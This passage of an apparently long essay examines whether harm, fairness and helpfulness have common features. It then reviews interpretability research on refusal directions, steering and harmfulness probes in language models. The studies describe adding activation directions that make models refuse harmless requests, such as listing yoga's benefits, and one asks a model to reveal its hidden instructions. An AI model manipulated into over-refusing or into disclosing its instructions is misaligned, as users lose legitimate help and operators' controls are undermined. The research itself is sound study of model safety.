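Johansson and Risberg think he gave up too early. They point out that if a definition wrongly counts keeping the golf clubs as harm, adding alternatives to it cannot help, because that would only include more cases. They propose that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely. The Joker's spray adversely affects Batman even though something worse would have replaced it, and the all-knowing being's belief does not affect Robin at all. Whether Batman harms Robin by deciding to keep the golf clubs is less clear, but it is just as unclear whether the decision adversely affects Robin's well-being, so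 the definition is vague in the same cases as the concept. They compare harm to murder. Poisoning someone and pushing someone out of an aeroplane are very different acts, but both can be intentional and wrongful killings.

Johansson and Risberg admit that the definition is less informative than its rivals. They do not define "adversely affect", and they doubt that a single principle explains it. One event may adversely affect a person because of what it causes, another because of what would have happened without it, and another because it is itself part of something bad. On this view, all harms share an evaluative feature, but different kinds of facts can give rise to it. This fits the counterexamples better than Bradley's scepticism does, since people who disagree about every proposed definition still agree that the Joker harmed Batman.

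### Harm as a template for moral judgment

Psychologists ask instead what people perceive when they call something harmful. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that moral judgment depends on a mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim. They open with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" is not a word, but readers immediately assume the man did something immoral.

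Acts match the template to different degrees, with no sharp boundary, and Schein and Gray cite Wittgenstein's example of games to explain why they don't look for one. When people had to judge quickly whether acts were harmful, they took about 600 milliseconds for murder and rape, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. The order was similar for judgments of immorality. The prototype model predicts this pattern, with murder near the centre of the category and gossip near the edge.

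Schein and Gray go further and claim that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm, including judgments of acts that look harmless. The best-known challenge comes from Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who described a case of consensual incest between siblings that was meant to rule out any harm. People still condemned it, and many could not say why. Schein and Gray answer that the participants did not accept the researchers' assumption that the act was harmless. In an earlier study of adults in Philadelphia and Brazil, 59 per cent identified someone the incest would harm.

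That is a good reply to the claim that people condemn acts they perceive as harmless, but it does less to show that the judgment of harm comes first. Schein and Gray themselves hold that influence runs both ways, so that harmful acts come to seem wrong and wrong acts come to seem harmful. The two judgments would therefore match closely whichever came first. This two-way influence is also a problem for anyone who collects ratings of harm to find a direction, because the ratings may partly measure disapproval.

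The template is also narrower than the philosophers' concept. Schein and Gray require an intentional agent, so a landslide that buries a village causes no harm in their sense. The agent must also cause the damage to the vulnerable person. A report about a surgeon operating on the survivor of a landslide contains an intentional agent, a vulnerable person and serious damage, but the surgeon did not cause the damage. A weighted sum that only checks for these three ingredients would still give the report a high score. A language model would need to represent who did what to whom before a direction could match the template.

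### Fairness as giving people their due

Suppose Ana and Ben earn £600 for clearing a garden. Ana worked eight hours and Ben four, and Ben needs £450 to avoid eviction. They would get £300 each if they divided the money equally, but Ana would get £400 and Ben £200 if they divided it by hours worked. If need comes first, Ben gets £450 and Ana £150. The psychologist Morton Deutsch argued in *Equity, Equality, and Need* (1975) that people tend to favour proportionality in groups whose main purpose is economic production, equality where the main purpose is good social relations, and need where it is the members' welfare. Ana and Ben might divide the money differently as business partners, friends or siblings, and each division could be fair.

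The best candidate for a common feature comes from the philosopher John Broome, who proposed in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason why a good is owed to a particular person, rather than a reason why it would be useful to them. If Ana and Ben have equal claims, they should get equal shares. Ana's claim is twice as strong as Ben's if work creates the claims, but his may be three times as strong as hers if need does. Broome's definition can also explain lotteries. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, they can't split it, but a lottery gives each an equal chance of receiving it.

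The definition covers many cases because it leaves open what creates a claim. Ana and Ben could both accept it and still disagree about whether rent or hours create one. They could also both accept the rule to treat like cases alike and disagree about which cases are alike. Some uses of "fair" fit the definition less well. A fair summary of a book represents the book accurately, and it isn't obvious that this requires comparing anyone's claims.

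### When fairness criteria conflict

Statisticians have tried to define fairness precisely enough to check, and found that several plausible criteria conflict. The dispute over these criteria began with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Its developer replied that a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

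Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that both statements can be true and that, in general, one more or less forces the other. Call the share of a group that reoffends its base rate, p. The precision of the program is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and its miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway. These are related by

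false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the program has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent.

| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Of these, missed | 10 | 4 |
| People flagged in total | 50 | 20 |
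| Flagged but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |

The program catches 80 per cent of reoffenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. But someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The designers could lower the first group's false positive rate, but only by changing its precision or its miss rate. As long as the base rates differ and the program flags some reoffenders and some people who would not reoffend, these three measures cannot all be equal across the groups.

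This theorem is about rates and does not by itself establish what fairness is. One could conclude that fairness requires all three equalities and that perfect fairness is often impossible, or one could deny that fairness requires all three. Brian Hedden takes the second view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the labels and predicts heads for any coin with a chance above one half. This does not seem unfair to anyone. Yet if the coins in one room tend to have higher chances than those in the other, the program's precision, miss rate and false positive rate can all differ between the rooms. Hedden argues that all but one of the standard criteria fail as requirements of fairness. The remaining criterion is that people with the same score should have the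 same rate of heads in both rooms.

Hedden's example is persuasive about coins but harder to apply to courts. Past injustice may have raised one group's arrest rate, and a perfectly accurate prediction could then pass that injustice on. Hedden's argument does establish that a criterion can conflict with others without being part of fairness. But a researcher who wants a fairness direction still has a practical problem. If some annotators judge a program by its false positives and others by its precision, the same program will appear among both the fair and the unfair examples.

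### Essentially contested concepts

W. B. Gallie thought that some disputes of this kind never end, even though the participants argue reasonably. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he considered concepts such as art, democracy and social justice. Each is something that people value, and is complex enough for people to rank its parts differently. Its meaning can also change as circumstances do. People who use such a concept know that others reject their use of it, and they defend their own with real arguments. Gallie compared them to supporters of rival teams in a championship that goes to whichever team plays best. Each team has its own style, and its supporters insist that this style is what playing well means.

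Fairness fits this description well. Ana can admit that need has some weight and still think that hours matter more. But contestation is different from family resemblance, where people can notice how the card game patience differs from football without concluding that anyone is misusing the word "game". People who dispute a fair wage do think the other side has made a mistake, which makes sense only if both sides are talking about the same thing. Gallie accounted for this by requiring that the rivals look back to a shared exemplar, an original achievement that all of them claim to continue. For fairness, it may be enough that they share the task of settling competing claims in a way that each person has reason to accept.

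A steering direction for fairness will probably favor one disputed conception over others. If an engineer computes it from stories about equal shares, it will represent fairness as equality. Adding stories about merit and need will not produce a conception that everyone accepts. Using equal amounts of each would only give the three principles equal weight, which is also contestable.

### Three senses of helpfulness

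Philosophers have written much less about helpfulness than about harm or fairness, and its best-known accounts now come from companies that need their models to be helpful. It can mean doing what someone asks, serving the aims behind the request, or serving the person's well-being. One act often does all three, but an act can also do one without the others.

| Act | Does what the person asked | Serves the person's further aims | Serves the person's well-being |
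|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a medicine label for a patient who asks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding cigarettes for a customer who is trying to quit | Yes | No | No |
| Pointing out a second error to a programmer who asked about the first | No | Yes | Little effect |
| Bringing soup to a grieving friend who has asked for nothing | No | No particular aim | Yes |

All four acts are helpful in an ordinary sense, but no column has a plain "yes" in every row. The shop assistant and the friend with the soup share none of the three features.

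Perhaps helping people means contributing to one of their ends. This definition covers the cigarettes, since the customer wants to buy them, and explains why it is natural to ask "helpful with what?" It has more trouble with the soup, because the friend may not want anything at the moment, and with vitamin drops that help a newborn, who doesn't have strong bones as a goal. Widening the definition to "an end or an interest" covers these cases too, but it then relies on two features instead of one. A person's ends and interests can also conflict. If the customer is trying to quit, the assistant is helpful with the purchase but unhelpful to their health.

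The constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 makes similar distinctions. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the final goals behind them. The programming case in the table is close to one of Anthropic's own examples, in which Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude should also respect unstated standards, such as the programming language a project already uses, and people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and it should give weight to a user's long-term well-being. Anthropic explicitly contrasts this kind of help with simply following instructions and with trying to please the user, which can resemble real help.

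A helpful act could be defined as one that its recipient would endorse on reflection, though this does not match the ordinary concept of helpfulness. A customer might regret buying cigarettes on reflection and still agree that the shop assistant was very helpful. The definition extends an idea from Anthropic's constitution, which appeals to what a person would endorse on reflection when discussing whether it is acceptable for them to rely on Claude. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may not be. The definition is still an attractive ideal for an assistant because it combines requests, aims and well-being in a single question.

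Anthropic is better understood as drawing a boundary for a purpose, which Wittgenstein allowed. Its list has to be weighed case by case and applies to more than one party, and the businesses that build products on Claude may want something different from the people who use them. An answer can also help one person by harming another, as when a recipe for poison helps a poisoner. So helpfulness is not the opposite of harm, and a direction computed by subtracting harmful answers from helpful ones would mix whether an answer helps with whether it harms.

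### Must a concept that people can learn have a pattern?

We can easily find a common feature for any of these concepts by joining all the features of its instances with "or". Every helpful act then has the feature "does what someone asked, or serves their aims, or serves their well-being". Wittgenstein objected that this is only playing with words, and his objection applies here too, because a list compiled from old instances gives no guidance about a new one.

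*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, argues against the view that right acts have nothing in common that we could state in non-evaluative terms. It starts from a premise most philosophers accept, that two acts cannot differ in being right unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way, such as in what happened or what someone intended. Children hear the word "right" applied to a limited number of acts and then apply it to new ones, largely in agreement with other speakers. The paper argues that they could not learn to do this from examples if right acts followed no pattern. It concludes that there must be a pattern in the non-evaluative facts, which competent speakers have learned to recognise.

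John McDowell took a very different view in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), arguing that someone who does not understand the point of an evaluative concept may be unable to see what its instances have in common. For example, silence, a joke or an expensive present can be cruel in some circumstances and kind in others. An outsider with a complete physical description of every cruel act so far might find no way of grouping them, and so be unable to tell whether a new act was cruel. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of the evaluative. On McDowell's view, cruel acts do have something in common, but only someone who appreciates why cruelty matters can see what it is.

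McDowell can accept that children learn from examples, because children already have some of the relevant concerns. They mind being hurt, and they care about what their parents care about. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that these reactions are also facts about the world. If cruel acts are those that produce a certain response in people with a certain upbringing, that is also a pattern, though one that includes the people as well as the acts. So they disagree partly about what counts as a pattern. McDowell denies that there is a grouping that would make sense to someone without those concerns, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith need only something regular enough for a learner to pick up.

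The learnability argument is therefore weaker support for a common feature than it may seem. People can learn a pattern of overlapping similarities, as the students did with Rosch and Mervis's letter strings, and they can learn a matching rule that no weighted sum can represent. A language model that uses "cruel" correctly in new sentences must have learned some regularity, but it learned from people whose shared concerns already shaped how they wrote about cruelty. It could have done so without any step that an outsider would recognise as a definition, and the argument does not imply that the regularity lies along one direction.

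Of the three concepts, harm has the strongest claim to a common feature, an adverse effect on someone's well-being. This feature is evaluative, and the facts that produce it vary from case to case, so a single direction could capture harm if the model has already computed that something is bad for someone. A direction that detects only slurs, threats and dangerous chemicals would miss other kinds of harm.

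Different ideas of fairness serve a common purpose and may share a common form, in that they all require people to get what they have a claim to. People disagree about what gives someone a claim, and any set of examples will favour some answers over others. Two fairness directions could therefore differ because the people who chose the examples had a real moral disagreement.

The case for a common feature is weakest for helpfulness. In ordinary use, an act can be helpful because it satisfies a person's requests, aims or interests, and a definition that covers all three has to list them as alternatives. Anthropic can decide how an assistant should balance them, and training may teach a model to follow that decision. If an engineer then found a single direction for helpfulness, it might represent the company's policy rather than a feature common to helpful acts.

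## Refusal: eleven kinds of refusal and one behavioural control

A chat model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because the model cannot do it, or because a necessary detail is missing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction governed refusal in 13 open chat models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) then found several independent directions with that effect, as well as cones of them, where a cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions. Both studies were about safety, so they left open whether the same control governs refusals when the request is not dangerous.

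### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They took eleven sets of prompts from four public datasets, all prompts that a model should not simply carry out.

| Ground for refusing | Sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Safety or policy | General harmful requests; requests with safety concerns; hate speech; help with crimes; inappropriate topics; professional advice the model is not qualified to give |
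| Missing capability | Unsupported requests, such as transcribing a recording; questions that treat the model as a person with a body or a past |
| Underspecified request | Incomplete requests; requests too ambiguous to answer |
| Over-refusal | A set built around harmless requests that look dangerous |

For each set, the researchers gave a model 32 of these prompts and 32 harmless ones, recorded its activations just before it began to answer, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They used three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, all small by 2026 standards.

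The name of the over-refusal set is misleading. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as one about how to annihilate bed bugs. But the direction for this set came from subtracting harmless prompts that look dangerous from prompts that are unsafe, so it is another safety direction with a harder contrast set. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. It was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful requests the model had rightly refused, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10.

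Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found more overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine similarity of 0.41. But their over-refusal direction changed with the task. It was different when the model wrongly refused to translate an alarming sentence than when it wrongly refused to judge the sentence's sentiment.

### Two clusters of directions

In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of the eleven directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a median of 0.57 across the 55 pairs. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were very similar, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same set had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

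The directions for the six safety and policy sets and the over-refusal set formed one cluster, and those for the missing-capability and underspecified sets formed another. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 within the first cluster, 0.64 within the second, and 0.42 between directions from different clusters.

The clusters may partly reflect where the prompts came from. All four sets in the smaller cluster came from the CoCoNot dataset, and so did the requests with safety concerns. Those requests belong to the safety cluster, but their direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the four directions in the smaller cluster. For the general harmful requests, which came from the WildGuardMix dataset, the average is only 0.24. Joad and colleagues took the harmless prompts for every CoCoNot set from WildGuardMix, so each CoCoNot direction may include a general difference between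 the two datasets, such as how their prompts are worded.

Subject matter is a less likely explanation. The researchers had a language model label the topic of every prompt and grouped the labels into 18 subjects. Each of the eleven sets covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all of them.

### Steering with the eleven directions

Joad and colleagues tested whether these directions had different effects by adding each one while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that an unsteered model would refuse half of each group. A direction that made the model better at recognising danger would make it refuse more of the harmful prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones.

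The table gives the results for four of the directions, at the strengths used for the main comparison.

| Direction added | Gemma: harmful / harmless refused | Llama: harmful / harmless refused | Qwen: harmful / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Ambiguous requests | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 90% |
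| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Steering raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. In Gemma, each of the eleven directions brought both refusal rates to at least 92 per cent. The direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Otherwise, directions far apart in activation space worked like a single control.

At these strengths, though, the directions had little room to differ, because vectors that make a model refuse nearly everything all look alike. Joad and colleagues therefore also tried weaker steering and found that the curves had similar shapes. The safety directions reached their full effect at lower strengths, and for all the directions the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was widest at moderate strengths. The details of these curves are less reliable than the main results.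 In the table for Llama, for example, the unsteered model refuses 44 per cent of harmful prompts and 26 per cent of harmless ones, although both figures should be 50 per cent by design.

The classifier that counted refusals agreed with human annotators on 96 per cent of the replies they labelled unanimously, but when they were divided, it sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal. The refusal rate can therefore include both confused replies and moral objections from a steered model.

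The directions differed more in how they made the models refuse. One test prompt was a question about how to steal money from an old lady. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced the answer that an AI is incapable of stealing. The direction for incomplete requests produced a claim that the model did not understand the question, and the direction for general harmful requests produced an answer about theft being illegal and immoral.

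Joad and colleagues checked this pattern on 25 harmful prompts per direction, using a language model to classify the reason given in each reply. Gemma always claimed incapacity when steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, and always cited safety when steered with the one for general harmful requests. With the direction for incomplete requests, it described the request as unclear in 76 per cent of refusals. The effect was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason for nine of the eleven directions.

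Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured how steering changed the model's wording on prompts it already refused. They asked Gemma 2 9B to reveal its hidden instructions and added a direction computed by subtracting ordinary requests from harmful ones. Phrases from a list of safety language, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size left the rate between 1.13 and 2.16, so the rise was specific to the harm direction. More than 80 per cent of the replies were still refusals. The experiment used only ten prompts, and the list included "I cannot provide", which could appear in almost any refusal, so some of the increase may not have been about safety.

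### Shared features and shared circuits

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions had such similar effects. For each of the eleven sets, they ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered. They kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 features. In each of three layers of Gemma, between 878 and 893 features were on all eleven lists. The researchers describe these as a shared core, with a tail of features specific to a few kinds of refusal. Some features in the tail responded to requests for audio transcription, for example, and others to requests for harassing messages.

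The size of the core is probably exaggerated. According to Khindkar and Povarova, an autoencoder of this kind has only about 91 features active at a time in one of these layers. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many features that hardly distinguish the two groups of prompts, and the same ones could appear in all eleven lists. A smaller selection gives better evidence that the features affect refusal. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts again rose together when Joad and colleagues added a single direction built from the ten highest-ranked features for a set. Random features had a much weaker effect.

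The shared features are also hard to interpret. The researchers used GPT-4 to label features based on the prompts that activated them most. With the combined data, GPT-4 labelled one feature as a response to requests for harmful public messages, but with CoCoNot prompts alone, it labelled the same feature as a response to requests for a medium the model cannot handle. The feature might represent something common to both cases or have several unrelated uses.

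Very different directions can also lead to much the same computation in a model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed refusal vectors by three methods in two small models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90 per cent. The study dealt only with safety refusals, so it does not show that refusals for different reasons use the same connections.

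### A common act and a common reason

A model can refuse for many different reasons, and those reasons may share no feature even if a single direction controls refusal. Similarly, a referee can use the same whistle to stop a football match because of an injury, thick fog or a crowd on the pitch. The whistle stops play every time, but we can't infer from this that the causes have anything in common.

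Steering can make a model refuse even when there is no good reason to. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, adding the refusal direction made a model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The reply included the kind of reason that usually accompanies refusals of harmful requests.

*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to prompts about biological research, records whether a model refused and separately assigns the stated reason to one of 16 categories. One category is for replies in which the model claims that it cannot do the task, rather than that it should not.

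In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction inside models. They wrote 213 groups of four matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a nonexistent person, which the model cannot know, and another for a real person's private number, which it should not give out. Each had a closely worded counterpart that the model could properly answer. Subtracting the answerable prompts from their counterparts gave one direction for "cannot know" and another for "should not".

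The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models at the layer where they were most similar, much higher than the average of 0.42 between Joad and colleagues' two clusters. The closer matching may explain part of this gap, since it removes many differences in topic and wording that would otherwise separate the directions.

Son and colleagues also trained linear probes on safety refusals and found that they classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 per cent. These probes seem to have relied more on signs of missing knowledge, which do not help to identify a private phone number.

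The researchers conclude that a model selects refusal first and specifies the reason later. When they translated the two directions in the final layer into words, the shared part favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the difference separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. This fits the idea that refusals are a common act with different explanations. But a model presumably has to detect some problem with a request before it selects refusal, so the late layers may only put into words a reason that earlier layers already used.

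Even the act of refusing may not always be controlled by the same single direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in two small models. When the models refused because an instruction told them to turn down everything, even five directions together did not control refusal reliably, although the replies looked much like the refusals of harmful requests.

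### Danger or a style of speech?

A direction computed from refusals could represent how a prompt is phrased instead of whether it is dangerous. Many harmful prompts in safety tests are direct commands, such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb". If the contrast set contains fewer commands, the difference in means will partly reflect the contrast between commands and descriptions. To separate phrasing from danger, a researcher can compare four texts: a request for a tutorial about bombs, the same request about candles, a plain statement about bombs and a plain statement about candles.

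A small informal experiment used 20 such groups of four on nine models. It derived its direction from 15 pairs of opposed phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". A text's position along this direction depended far more on whether it was a request or a statement than on whether its content was harmful. On average, being a request or a statement accounted for 64 per cent of the variation left after setting aside the other factors, compared with 8 per cent for harmful content.

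The experiment is a reason to control for style, but it has serious limits and does not show that the eleven directions track style alone. Its direction came from the openings of replies, whereas Arditi and Joad computed theirs from harmful and harmless requests, so it may not measure the same thing. Turning a request into a statement also changes much more of the sentence than replacing "bomb" with "candle", which alters little more than a word. A statement gives the model nothing to refuse, and a good refusal direction should arguably distinguish it from a request. None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test whether adding the direction changed their behaviour.

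The same problem affects other comparisons. In Maskey and colleagues' study, a probe distinguished harmful requests from wrongly refused harmless ones almost perfectly from the model's first layer. They warn that it may have detected only differences in wording, because the two groups of requests came from different datasets.

Joad and colleagues tried to separate the reason for refusing from the topic. They had a language model rewrite the prompts used to compute a direction, keeping the subject but inviting a different kind of refusal, and then computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts. When safety prompts became requests for something beyond the model's abilities, 26 of 50 steered replies claimed incapacity, up from 6 without steering. Three rewrites that went the other way, towards safety, raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites had no such effect.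 The reason for refusing therefore seems to matter apart from the topic, but the rewriting also changed the phrasing, so the effect could still come from style. Son and colleagues' matched prompts address that objection better, because their dangerous and unanswerable requests have nearly the same form.

### Refusal under the three tests

Refusal only partly passes the sorting test. The best evidence is that transfer between Son and colleagues' two kinds of refusal worked fairly well from safety to knowledge but poorly the other way. As with the insult direction in the invented example, success depends on which kind supplied the training examples. In Gemma, the directions for rightful and wrongful refusals are also nearly at right angles, so a direction that detects one may miss the other.

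The result of the steering test depends on the intended change. Nearly all of the eleven directions can make a model refuse more on every kind of prompt tested. This seems to match the classical model's prediction of the same effect on every instance, although the reasons for refusing have no obvious definition in common. At high strength, however, the directions are bad at making a model refuse only what it should, because it refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A direction for harm would have to distinguish between the two, and some researchers have found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

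Refusal fails the structure test. The eleven directions together preserve some of the relations between kinds of refusal, as the two clusters show, but no single direction does. In Gemma, adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it say it was unable to help, even when the request was plainly criminal. Steering more strongly along a direction makes refusal more likely, but it cannot make the model give the reason that fits the request.

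## Harmfulness: fifty-five subtypes and one dominant direction

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, some direction should track whether a request is dangerous even when the model answers it. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *Death by a Thousand Directions* by dividing harm into 55 kinds, from racial hate and weapons to employment scams and tax planning, and training a linear probe for each. The probes were nearly parallel, which suggests that a single direction could cover all 55 kinds. But the researchers contrasted every kind of harm with the same ten harmless prompts, which may explain part of the similarity.

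### Fifty-five probes

The researchers trained each probe on ten harmful questions of one kind and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday requests. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the main experiments and repeated most of them on Qwen2 7B. They trained probes at every layer on the output of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens.

On held-out data from the same sources, the probes in Llama were right about 90 per cent of the time, with an average AUROC of about 0.97. No kind of harm was noticeably harder to classify than the others. This is a weak test, though, because the held-out tenth of such a small dataset is about two prompts.

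Shah and colleagues then tested the probes on 100 harmful requests from another dataset and 100 school maths problems, counting a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Average accuracy fell to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probes did fairly well on harmful requests in the middle layers but classified too many as safe in the first and last layers. Qwen's probes missed more harmful requests than Llama's. The harmless prompts were all maths problems, which are easy to tell apart from requests for help with a crime, so this test also did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

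### Effective rank

To measure how closely the probes agreed, Shah and colleagues computed their effective rank, which is the number of directions needed to account for most of a set of vectors. They treated the 55 weight vectors at each layer as the rows of a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This procedure looks for the direction along which the vectors extend furthest. It projects each vector onto a candidate direction, squares the results and adds them up. The direction with the largest total is the dominant direction, and its total is σ₁². The procedure then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those it has already found, which gives σ₂², σ₃² and so on. All the totals together equal the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, or their energy. The effective rank at a threshold τ is the smallest K for which

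(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) ÷ (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

Suppose there were only two probes, with weights (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 34. The first coordinate contributes 16 + 16 = 32 and the second 1 + 1 = 2, so the dominant direction carries 94 per cent of the energy. The effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 0.9 but 2 at 0.95.

In Llama, the effective rank at a threshold of 0.95 was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If all the weight vectors had the same length, a typical probe would be within about 13 degrees of the dominant direction. Qwen's probes reached an effective rank of 1 only at lower thresholds.

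Energy depends on a vector's distance from zero, not from the average probe, so anything that all 55 probes share adds to the dominant direction, whatever its source.

### The same ten harmless prompts

A probe can use any difference between its two groups of prompts. If the ten Alpaca prompts have a distinctive style, all 55 probes can use it, even if the kinds of harm have nothing in common.

An invented example, using differences in means, shows how large this effect can be. The first three coordinates stand for features specific to scams, hate speech and weapons, and the fourth for a style of wording that occurs only in the shared harmless prompts, which average (0, 0, 0, 5). Each kind of harm also has its own set of harmless questions, matched to the harmful ones in subject and style. The weapons set might include a question about how a museum stores its swords. For simplicity, every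 matched set averages (0, 0, 0, 0).

| Kind of harm | Average activation | Minus the shared harmless set | Minus its own matched set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, −5) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Hate speech | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −5) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Weapons | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −5) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

With the shared set, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The dominant direction carries 76 of the 78 units of energy, or 97 per cent, so the effective rank at 0.95 is 1. With the matched sets, the three directions are at right angles and the effective rank is 3, although the harmful prompts are the same.

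The dominant direction from the shared set is proportional to (1, 1, 1, −15), so it mostly measures the absence of Alpaca's style. The museum question, at (0, 0, 0, 0), scores almost as high as the three harms. A classifier with a threshold halfway between the harms and the shared harmless set would flag the museum question as harmful.

Llama's probes may not have worked this way, but several findings fit the explanation. Scherbakov's directions for a single concept agreed only loosely when they came from separate small batches of stories. Shah and colleagues used about as few examples, yet their probes for different kinds of harm agreed far more closely. The two studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that Shah's probes all used the same data for half of their training set.

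The words that the probes score highly also raise doubts about what they detect. When Shah and colleagues ran the probes on a sample of web text, the weapons probe in one layer and the data theft probe in another shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Probes also gave high scores to "threat" in a forecast of thunderstorms and to "confidential" in a sentence about a club's secret recipe.

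The most direct control would be to give each kind of harm its own matched harmless prompts, as in the last column of the table, with none shared between kinds. If the effective rank stayed close to 1, the common component would probably have something to do with harm. An easier check would be to train 55 probes for harmless subjects, such as gardening and chess, against the same ten Alpaca prompts. If those probes were nearly parallel too, the original result would be poor evidence about harm. Subtracting the average probe before computing the rank would not settle the question, because it would remove a genuine common component as well as a spurious one.

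In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace contrasted harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts to compute directions for seven kinds of harm. They used 1,000 harmful prompts for each kind and computed the directions at 39 points in the model's training. At the earliest point the model's weights were still random, so it could not have learned anything about harm. Yet the directions already separated held-out harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts well, with AUROCs of around 0.9. Differences in vocabulary probably explain much of this, because rewording the test prompts lowered the early AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. In another test, the harmless prompts were cleaned-up versions of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure, and the directions from the untrained model did little better than guessing.

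### Removing the direction and steering away from it

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. If w is the probe's weight vector, the removal replaces an activation x with

x' = x − [(x · w) ÷ (w · w)] w

so that every activation scores zero along w. The new probes were still right about 87 per cent of the time, which means that no single direction held all the information that separates the two groups.

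This is weaker evidence for several kinds of harmfulness than it may seem. Prompts from two datasets differ in many ways, and many different settings of a probe's thousands of weights can fit twenty prompts. The new probes were also close to parallel, with an effective rank of 1 in every layer at a threshold of 0.84. They may reflect another general difference between the two datasets.

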